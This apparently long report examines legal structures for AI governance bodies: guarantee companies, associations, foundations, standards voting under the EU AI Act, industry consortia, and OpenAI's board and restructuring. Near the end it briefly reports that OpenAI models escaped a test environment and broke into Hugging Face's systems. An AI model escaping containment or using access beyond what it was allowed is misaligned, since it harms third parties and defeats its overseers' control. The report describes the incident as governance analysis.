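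In a statement after the meeting, Nominet announced that two of the four directors who had lost their board seats, Eleanor Bradley and Ben Hill, would remain as executives. The remaining board promised a change in strategic direction. In November, members elected two new directors for three-year terms, according to Nominet's *2021 Non-Executive Director Election Result*.

For an AI body, this power could help or harm the public. Nominet's members used it to return the company to what they saw as its mission, but they were also its customers and had a commercial interest in how it spent its income. If AI developers were the voting members of a company that tested their models, they could use the same section to dismiss directors whose testing they considered too strict.

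### Lehtimäki v Cooper: a court tells a member how to vote

Members of an ordinary company can generally vote in their own interest. In *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that members of a charitable guarantee company do not always have that freedom.

The charity was the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, which Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper set up in 2002, when they were married. It had more than $4 billion in assets and only three members, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) notes. After the marriage broke down, Cooper agreed to resign as a member and trustee, and the charity was to grant $360 million to a new charity she had founded. Because the grant was connected with a director's departure, the Companies Act required the members to approve it. Hohn and Cooper both had a conflict of interest, so only the third member, Dr Lehtimäki, would vote.

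The trustees had already asked the High Court to decide whether the charity should make the grant. The judge found that the grant was in the charity's best interests and ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it. The Court of Appeal cancelled the order, reasoning that Lehtimäki had not threatened to breach any duty and intended to do what he thought best for the charity. The Supreme Court restored the order.

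All the justices supported the order but disagreed about why the court could make it. Lady Arden gave the judgment on whether Lehtimäki owed a duty at all. She compared a charitable company to a trustee, because such a company must use its assets only for charitable purposes, and concluded that its members owe a duty of loyalty to those purposes. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court rules on the fiduciary duties of members of charitable companies* stresses that members owe this duty to the charity's objects, not to the company itself.

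Lord Briggs and two other justices supported the order to vote. They reasoned that a member may follow personal judgement only while reasonable people could still disagree, so Lehtimäki would breach his duty by voting against the grant once a court had decided it was best for the charity. Lady Arden rejected this reasoning because any member who declined to carry out a transaction that a court had approved at the trustees' request would automatically be in breach. She feared that this would undermine charities whose members expect a real say. She thought the court could intervene only because the case was exceptional, as the founders' quarrel threatened the charity's existence.

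Mills (2020), in *Where duty lies*, points out that the ruling covers only votes on payments of this kind, and that Lady Arden left members' other duties for courts to work out as cases arise. A Modern Law Review note, *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2021), contrasts the charity's tiny membership with mass-membership bodies such as the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds. It would be strange to expect a subscriber to such a body to investigate a grant before voting on it. Courts can probably treat the two kinds of membership differently, since Lady Arden accepted that a charity's constitution shapes its members' duties.

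A charity that tests AI models would probably be more like Hohn and Cooper's foundation if its members were a few universities and companies. An AI developer among those members could not safely assume that it was free to vote for whatever suited its own products. The ruling would not have constrained Nominet's members, because they had no charitable purpose to serve.

### DeepMind's plan to leave Google's ownership

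DeepMind's founders wanted the guarantee form because it has no shareholders. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and between 2016 and 2021 the founders tried to negotiate a new structure, which they called a "global interest company". They thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

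Business Insider reported later that year that the founders had sought to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee. Google would no longer have owned DeepMind, but would have remained its main funder and main customer. It would also have received an exclusive licence to DeepMind's technology, with limits on uses such as weapons and surveillance.

The founders also looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of the co-founder Demis Hassabis, says that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the laboratory's independence from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing the book, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release the laboratory.

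Hoffman's $1 billion pledge was large for a donor, but it would have covered only about a year and a half of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate of £477 million a year. A guarantee company could have accepted the money as a gift or a loan but could not have issued shares in return, and few other investors would have provided the next billion on those terms.

Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Wall Street Journal presented the decision as one example of large technology companies tightening their control over AI research. UK law has no procedure for converting a share company directly into a guarantee company, so the founders would have needed to set up a new company and persuade Google to transfer the staff and research to it. Because a guarantee company has no shareholders, Google would have given up its claim on DeepMind's profits, the proceeds of any later sale and the power to dismiss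 the board. It had paid for the laboratory and funded its losses for seven years, and a licence would have replaced only part of that. Google held all the votes, so the founders could not force the change.

After the talks failed, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind's directors still report under section 172(1). In their statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, they say they intended to promote the company's long-term success. In a subsidiary with one shareholder, success "for the benefit of its members as a whole" means success for the benefit of the parent.

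In March 2026 Axios argued that Google's ownership might have become Hassabis's greatest asset, because Google's cash spared DeepMind from having to seek capital as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Five months later Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over leadership of the unit, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

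The same article reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, took a different route to independence by leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean said it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google could become an investor because the new company has shares, whereas DeepMind's founders had asked Google to give up ownership altogether.

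### Public regulators and their members

Some British regulators are guarantee companies too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, has been one since it began in 1985 as the Securities and Investments Board, and has changed its name twice. Its power to fine firms and withdraw their licences comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The firms it regulates pay for it through compulsory fees, but this does not make them members, so they cannot dismiss its board as Nominet's registrars did.

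The FCA's members have traditionally been the people who sit on its board, so a members' vote to dismiss a director would be a vote by that director's colleagues. The Treasury appoints the chair and the chief executive and takes part in choosing most of the other directors. It can remove the people it appoints only on limited grounds, such as incapacity, serious misconduct or a conflict of interest.

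The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, is also a guarantee company. The FCA appoints its directors and can remove them, but needs the Treasury's approval to appoint or remove the chair. Their terms of appointment must keep them independent of the FCA when they run the complaints scheme.

The British government could use the same design to move the AI Security Institute out of its ministry and give it its own board, budget and constitution. Ministers could keep control by reserving the appointments for themselves. Parliament would still have to pass a law before the Institute could compel a developer to submit a model for testing.

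## Associations: the members' meeting as the highest authority

In Switzerland, a few people can make their association a legal person by agreeing on written statutes, the continental name for a constitution. Unlike a British guarantee company, the association does not need a public registrar to incorporate it. Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code*, in Lawbrary's English translation, requires the association to have a non-commercial purpose, such as a scientific, charitable or political one. The statutes must describe its objects, resources and organisation, and show that the founders intend it to be a legal person. The founders need no starting capital.

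Associations do much of the world's work on AI standards. ISO, the international standards body, is a Swiss association. The three bodies that write official European standards are associations too: CEN and CENELEC under Belgian law, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications and related technology, under French law.

### How a Swiss association works

An association with a non-commercial purpose can still earn money. It can run a testing business to pay for its scientific work, for example, but it must then enter itself in the commercial register. Swiss courts also allow trade associations to use the form to promote their members' economic interests, as long as the association does not run a commercial business itself. A group that does not meet the conditions for legal personality counts as a simple partnership under article 62 of Legislationline's *Civil Code of the Swiss Confederation*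 (1907), and its members can be personally liable for its debts.

Article 64 of the *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (1907, in droit-bilingue.ch's translation) makes the general meeting of members the association's supreme governing body. The committee (the association's board) normally calls the meeting, but one fifth of the members can require one. By default, the meeting elects the committee, can dismiss it at any time, and decides everything that the statutes do not assign to someone else.

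Each member has one vote unless the statutes provide otherwise, and a majority of the members present decides. The Code sets no quorum. If 40 members of a 300-member association come to the meeting, 21 of them can replace the committee. A small, organised group can therefore take over an association if the other members don't attend. By default, the general meeting also decides who may join, which offers some protection. Under the UK's model articles for guarantee companies, the directors decide who may join.

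Article 68, on conflicts of interest, excludes members from any vote on a transaction or dispute between themselves and the association, according to the translation on droit-bilingue.ch. If an AI developer belonged to a Swiss association that tested models, it could not vote on the association's contract to test the developer's model. It could still vote on how strict the tests should be for everyone, which would probably matter more to it.

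Members can always leave, but by law they must give six months' notice, ending at the close of the calendar year. A company that gives notice in June 2027 leaves that December, while one that waits until July remains a member, and generally owes fees, until the end of 2028. Members cannot sell or bequeath their membership.

Under Article 74, nobody can force a member to accept a change in the association's purpose. A member who objects can leave without serving out the notice period and may be able to challenge the decision in court.

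Creditors of a Swiss association can claim only against its own assets, unless its statutes also make the members liable. Its members need not promise anything beyond the fees the statutes require, whereas a guarantee company's members must promise at least a token sum.

### Germany, France, Belgium and England

A German association becomes a legal person when a local court enters it in the register of associations, which normally requires at least seven members. LAION, which publishes large open datasets for training AI, took this form. The photographer Robert Kneschke was therefore able to sue the association itself over the use of a picture in one of those datasets, without having to work out which of its volunteers was responsible.

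German law protects an association's purpose more strongly than Swiss law does. Section 33 of the German Civil Code requires three quarters of the votes cast for an ordinary change to the statutes, but the consent of every member for a change of purpose. According to the translation in *Chapter 1. General provisions*, members who miss the meeting must consent in writing, so one member who never replies can block the change even in an association of 200. Founders can replace this rule in the statutes, and a large association has good reason to, since it may otherwise be unable to update its purpose. Anyone who relies on a German association's purpose therefore needs to check whether its statutes keep the unanimity rule.

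In France, the law of 1 July 1901 defines an association as an agreement by which two or more people pool their knowledge or activity for a purpose other than sharing profits. They can form one without telling anybody, but to give it legal capacity they must declare it to the authorities, who publish a notice in an official journal. The law has very few rules on how an ordinary association governs itself and does not require a general meeting, so the members' meeting is the highest authority only if the association's statutes make it so. Founders can instead give most of the power to a small board or to themselves, and members who dislike this may have no remedy except to leave.

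The Belgian international nonprofit association (AISBL, from its French initials) needs more official involvement at the start, because a royal decree makes it a legal person. Its purpose must be non-profit and internationally useful. Belgian law requires a general assembly and a board, but gives founders wide freedom to divide power between the two. Members can come from any country, which helps explain why so many European federations choose this form. It lets CEN and CENELEC, whose assemblies are made up of national bodies, use a voting system unlike an ordinary club's.

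An English unincorporated association exists only as a contract among its members, even if it has thousands of them and a detailed rulebook. It is not a legal person, so individuals must hold its property and sign its contracts. If a treasurer signs a £50,000 cloud-computing contract for the association and has to pay the supplier personally, the treasurer must then try to recover the money from the association's funds or from the members who approved the contract. Unless the rules include a power to amend them, every member must agree to any change.

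The form costs nothing and needs no filings, so it works for a reading group or a short-lived campaign. A body that employs staff or holds developers' confidential models for testing would be unwise to use it. English founders who want members to govern usually set up a guarantee company or, for a charity, a charitable incorporated organisation, and write the members' powers into its constitution.

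### The EU's withdrawn proposal

These differences make it awkward for an association to work across borders. In September 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive to make this easier for non-profit associations within the EU, following a resolution that Parliament passed in February 2022 (European Parliament, *European cross-border associations*, 2023). Each member state would have created a new type of association in its national law. Once an association of this type was registered in one state, the other states would have recognised it automatically.

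Parliament approved the proposal at first reading in March 2024, but the national governments in the Council also had to agree. They were still discussing it in October 2025, when the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Civil Society Europe's *Work Programme 2026* (2025) links the decision to the closure of the Commission unit that had prepared the directive. In January 2026, a coalition of non-profit and philanthropic organisations asked the Commission to reverse its decision (Civil Society Europe, *Open Letter Stop the ECBA Withdrawal*, 2026).

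By June 2026 the Commission had withdrawn the proposal and the European University Association was calling for its revival, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EUA calls on EC to revive directive on cross-border associations* (2026). An AI body that wants members across Europe therefore still has to pick one country's law, and may have to register again or open a branch in any other country where it wants to employ people or raise money.

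### Who votes on AI standards

ISO admits one national standards body per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom or DIN for Germany. Companies and individuals cannot join. Full members have one vote each in the general assembly, so Luxembourg's body has as much voting power as China's.

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. National bodies can join the committee as participating members, which are obliged to vote, or as observers. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count. A draft with 29 votes in favour and 11 against fails because more than a quarter of the votes are negative.

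CEN and CENELEC also have one member per country, but they take population into account. A European standard needs support from at least 55% of the members that vote, and those supporters must represent at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have well over 35% of that population, so they could block a standard that every other country wanted. Four countries could not block such a large majority in ISO.

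CEN and CENELEC also require every member to adopt each approved European standard as a national standard "without any alteration", according to the notice at the front of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A national body must publish the standard even if it voted against it. ISO does not impose this obligation on its members.

ETSI admits companies directly, alongside public authorities, universities and others. A company's fee and number of votes both rise with its turnover in the sector, so a large equipment maker has many more votes than a start-up. The EU became concerned that large firms, including firms based outside Europe, could outvote national representatives on standards that support its laws. Since July 2023, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Companies can still do the technical work on those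 standards at ETSI.

Companies that are excluded from membership can still take part in standards work, because their employees can join the national committees that advise each standards body. Those committees nominate experts to the international and European groups. A multinational with offices in ten countries can apply to join ten national committees, while a consumer group that works in one country can usually join only one.

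### How a committee's text comes to support the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, but it states many of them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write these standards. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to complete the process.

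| Step | Who decides | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for standards | European Commission | 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21, by consensus | A working group led by a small-business organisation |
| Enquiry | National members vote and comment; the public can comment | Opened in late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National members | Not required after a positive enquiry |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
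| Citation in the EU's Official Journal | European Commission | October 14, 2026 |

The last step gives the standard its legal effect. Regulators treat a provider that follows a cited standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Providers may comply another way, but must then show that their method is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12 and its citation to October 14.

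The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Other standards that providers will need are less advanced. For example, the one on risk management went to national members for enquiry only in May 2026.

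The delays also changed the members' role. In October 2025 the technical board through which CEN and CENELEC's members manage standards work allowed several AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. National members still vote at the enquiry, so they can reject a draft. But a member that supports a draft but asks for a correction may have to adopt the uncorrected text as its national standard.

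The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attended as observers. Its influence comes from controlling the first and last steps of the process. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. It also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing ISO and IEC management standard for AI, could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, so approval by ISO and the IEC gave the standard no special legal weight under the Act. One reason for the ruling was that ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

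The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

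That figure does not settle the dispute. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant had asked for those clients' names. The headcount also does not show who has time to write the drafts. The Commission could not check the experts' employers itself because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality and risk management. But none of the four is a member of CEN or CENELEC, so they can influence the text of a standard but cannot vote against it.

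The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, and suggests ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations whose members decide how much to publish about their meetings.

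### When the members are the AI companies

In a standards body made up of national members, companies have to work through those members' votes, whereas in an industry body they vote directly. These bodies may be associations in law or, in the United States, nonprofit corporations with members.

A trade association's statutes usually state whom it serves. The *Articles of Association* (2023) of BVDW, a German digital industry association, commit it to promoting its members' professional interests and to protecting them against third parties, including "authorities and legislators as well as the public". A board that followed this purpose could support a safety rule because it would increase customers' trust, but would find it hard to justify supporting one that harmed members more than it helped them, however much the public benefited.

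Many technology consortia sell membership in tiers. The Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, typically lets each top-tier company appoint a member of a project's governing board, while companies in the cheaper tiers jointly elect a few representatives. In December 2025 it launched the Agentic AI Foundation to look after shared technology for connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the first projects, and the other top-tier members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund inside the Linux Foundation, not a separate legal person.

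Suppose a consortium has eight members that each pay $500,000 a year and appoint one director, and 100 members that each pay $10,000 a year and together elect two directors. The eight provide 80% of the money and hold 80% of the board seats, though they are about 7% of the members. This arrangement is closer to a share company than to the Swiss default of one member, one vote. The consortium can defend it by arguing that the large members pay for most of the work and would not join without a say in how their money is spent.

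In the Agentic AI Foundation, that money can buy a company a say in which projects receive funding, but not the right to rewrite their code. The governing board controls the budget, recruits members and accepts new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. This separation is weaker in practice if the same companies employ most of the engineers who maintain a project.

The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. American tax law treats it as a business association, not a charity. Its founders limited membership to companies that develop and deploy such models and show a strong commitment to safety. They also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, which can warn the members about a bad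 decision but cannot block it.

A good argument for such a closed club is that companies are more likely to disclose problems to a few rivals that have promised to do the same than to a public body that might have to publish what it learns. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer finds a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon, the others can test their own models for the flaw before outsiders hear of it.

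The same structure is poorly suited to imposing rules that members dislike. A member can resign, and an association of six would then lose a large part of its income and much of its claim to speak for the industry. The others therefore have a reason to settle for what the least willing member will accept. Competition law also limits what members can agree. The EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements covers decisions by associations of businesses, so developers who agreed through their association to delay new models would need to show that the agreement was lawful.

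MLCommons, an American nonprofit whose members include chip makers, AI developers and universities, faces the conflict more directly because it publishes benchmarks that compare its members' products. In its speed tests, companies that submit results review one another's entries before publication, and each has a reason to expose a competitor that cheats. For AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 test prompts secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

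Those safeguards make it harder to cheat on a test, but they do not determine how demanding the test is. AILuminate awards most of its grades by comparing a chatbot with a reference built from existing open models. A "good" grade means the chatbot is roughly as safe as that reference, which may or may not be safe enough for the public. Rivals have little reason to challenge a lenient scale if it benefits all of them.

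Rules on who may vote address that problem better. Under the balance test used by the American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, no single interest group should make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards. If an AI consortium applied that test and counted developers as one group, the developers could not pass a weak standard without support from users, researchers or others. The consortium would then have to pay for those people to attend its meetings.

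## Foundations, trusts and nonprofits without members

Founders who fear that members would vote in their own interests can choose a form without members. Nobody inside the organisation can then dismiss the whole board. Usually the directors also choose their successors, which makes the board self-perpetuating.

If an organisation has no members, no rival can buy up votes and no faction can pack a meeting, but there are also no members to remove a bad board. Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models has seven directors, and four of them want easier tests. The four can outvote the other three, decline to renew their terms and replace them with people who agree. The members of an association or a guarantee company could reverse this at their next meeting, but in a body without members it takes a court, a regulator or an outsider with powers under the constitution.

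### Swiss and Dutch foundations

Under articles 80 and 81 of the Swiss Civil Code, a founder creates a foundation by dedicating assets to a particular purpose in a notarised deed or a will. In practice the authorities expect starting capital of about 50,000 francs, but a Swiss association needs none. The deed sets out how the board fills its seats. The founder cannot take the assets back, and can dismiss directors only if the deed reserves that right.

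The board cannot change the purpose by itself. Article 86 lets a public authority change the purpose if its meaning or effect has changed so much that the foundation has clearly drifted from what the founder wanted. Founders can also reserve a right to ask for a new purpose after ten years. A foundation created to test chatbots could probably get permission to test other AI systems if chatbots disappeared, but it could not switch to funding schools just because its directors had lost interest in testing.

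A federal, cantonal or local authority supervises the foundation and must make sure it uses its assets for its purpose. In serious cases the authority can dismiss directors. Supervision only partly replaces a members' meeting, because members can dismiss directors simply for choices they dislike, while the authority has to respect the board's discretion. Directors whose tests were lenient but allowed by the deed would probably keep their seats.

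Article 285 of Book 2 of the Dutch Civil Code defines the Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, as a legal person without members that uses assets for a stated purpose. It may not make distributions to its founders or directors. Creating one requires a notarial deed but no minimum capital, and no authority routinely supervises it. A court can dismiss a director for neglecting the role, at the request of the public prosecutor or an interested party. The board can amend the articles only if the articles allow it, so the founder decides how hard the purpose is to change.

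Dutch companies often use a *stichting* to hold votes. In 2013 the Mexican company América Móvil tried to buy KPN, the largest Dutch telecoms company. A *stichting* set up to protect KPN used an option to acquire preference shares with almost half of the votes, and América Móvil gave up the bid. An AI developer could set up the same defence against a buyer it considered reckless, but the defence would also protect the developer's managers from a buyer who wanted to make them more careful.

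### Purpose trusts and American nonprofits

A trust normally needs beneficiaries, because they are the people who can take a dishonest trustee to court. Charitable trusts are the traditional exception, since the state enforces them. Delaware also allows trusts for non-charitable purposes. The trust deed can name someone to enforce the purpose, and a court can appoint someone if the deed does not.

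Purpose trusts are well suited to holding a company's votes because they have no beneficiaries who expect dividends. Since 2022, one has held 2% of the clothing company Patagonia's stock, including all the voting shares. Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, under Delaware law. An enforcer can sue trustees who betray the purpose but normally has no say in who the trustees are, so trustees who choose their own successors are in effect a self-perpetuating board.

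Many American nonprofit corporations have no members either. Under section 5310 of California's Corporations Code, a nonprofit has no members unless its articles or bylaws create them. Without members, the board makes the decisions they would have made. The directors can amend the bylaws and, unlike a Swiss board, can usually change the purpose too, but charity law limits what they can do with money that donors gave for the old purpose.

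### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with a self-perpetuating board. From 2019 until October 2025, it managed the for-profit business through a company it owned. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, and a cap limited their profits. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

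Three directors left in 2023 and the board did not replace them, so it had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

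The four directors had the legal power to do this, and no shareholder could overrule them. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

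Altman returned after four days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined, including Bret Taylor, who now chairs it. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion.

The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not make anyone work there. If most of the researchers had left for Microsoft, which already had a licence to the technology, the directors would have controlled an organisation with little ability to pursue its mission. A members' meeting would have faced the same threat, so the lack of members did not cause the board's weakness. The board might have done better if it had given staff a specific and serious reason for its decision. Some might then have sided with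 the directors, but a vague accusation gave them little reason to do so.

### The Foundation's powers since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and make it a separate charity. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware became involved. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome:

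| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Managed it directly | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the current terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has power over OpenAI Group's board for as long as it holds its Class N shares. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or weaken the Class N rights. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with a narrow exception for acquisitions. A stock market listing therefore could not end the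 Foundation's control without its consent. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares.

Other shareholders can act against a director only through a vote to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held a 26% stake at the restructuring, so with one vote per share, holders of about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have had to vote together to remove a director against its wishes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

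The Group's charter also changes its directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests, but on safety and security OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the earlier example of a $500 million testing delay, they could not count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model, though they might still argue that the money would pay for research that serves the mission. The scope of the duty is also unclear because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

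The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the most direct power over releases. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board. Altman was one of its four original members but left that September, when it became an oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the Group's board but may attend all its meetings.

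Under OpenAI's safety framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the first decision on whether it is safe to release. The committee therefore depends on learning about a problem in time. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed and had met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony in a September review but noted that the reasons for the delays were still unknown.

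### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation's power to dismiss the Group's directors is of little use if the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the Group's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director.

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, as directors on both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. On September 9 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and the Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's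 AI testing body.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts eleven Foundation directors, of whom only Kolter and Christiano do not also sit on the Group's board. If all eleven vote, these two need four of the other nine to reach a majority. Under the agreement, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) will serve only on the Foundation's board. This wording could mean that an existing director had to leave the Group's board, but even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it criticises OpenAI for doing the minimum.

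OpenAI presents the structure much more favourably, calling it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone*, published when the restructuring closed. The company argues that because the Foundation and the Group have the same mission, commercial success and the mission advance together. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

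The claim about the industry is defensible on paper, because few developers have a committee outside the company with an explicit power to stop a release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals had. But she also thought that directors who sit on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

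Not For Private Gain points out that two of those directors, Vélez and Vince, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Separating the boards completely would not remove the financial pressure, because the Foundation's wealth consists largely of Group shares, and OpenAI has promised it more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The critics' strongest evidence concerns the committee's capacity. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the Group, or a chief executive of its own. In court, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Yet the agreement obliges the Group to lend the Foundation staff and resources for free, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs, so its directors can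 get the committee more staff if it is short of them.

This gap matters most when something goes wrong inside the company before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

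Christiano joined the OpenAI board after this incident. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano added that the appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

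### ICANN's outside electors

ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, has no members but found a way to make its board answer to outsiders. For years the main outside check on it was a contract with the US government, which could in theory have given the work to someone else. In March 2014 the government said it intended to give up this role. The groups that make internet policy through ICANN, such as domain registries, technical bodies and representatives of users, wanted another check in place first.

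The working group that designed the replacement first considered making these groups statutory members. In August 2015 it proposed a single member to act for all of them. Membership appealed because a member could remove directors and enforce its rights in court.

But California law gives members some powers that a nonprofit's bylaws cannot take away, such as suing on the corporation's behalf and voting to dissolve it. ICANN's board and other critics objected that this would shift power in untested ways, and that a few well-organised groups might capture the member. The working group could require broad agreement before the member used the powers the group wanted to create, but it could not be sure of restricting the statutory powers in the same way, and it dropped the idea.

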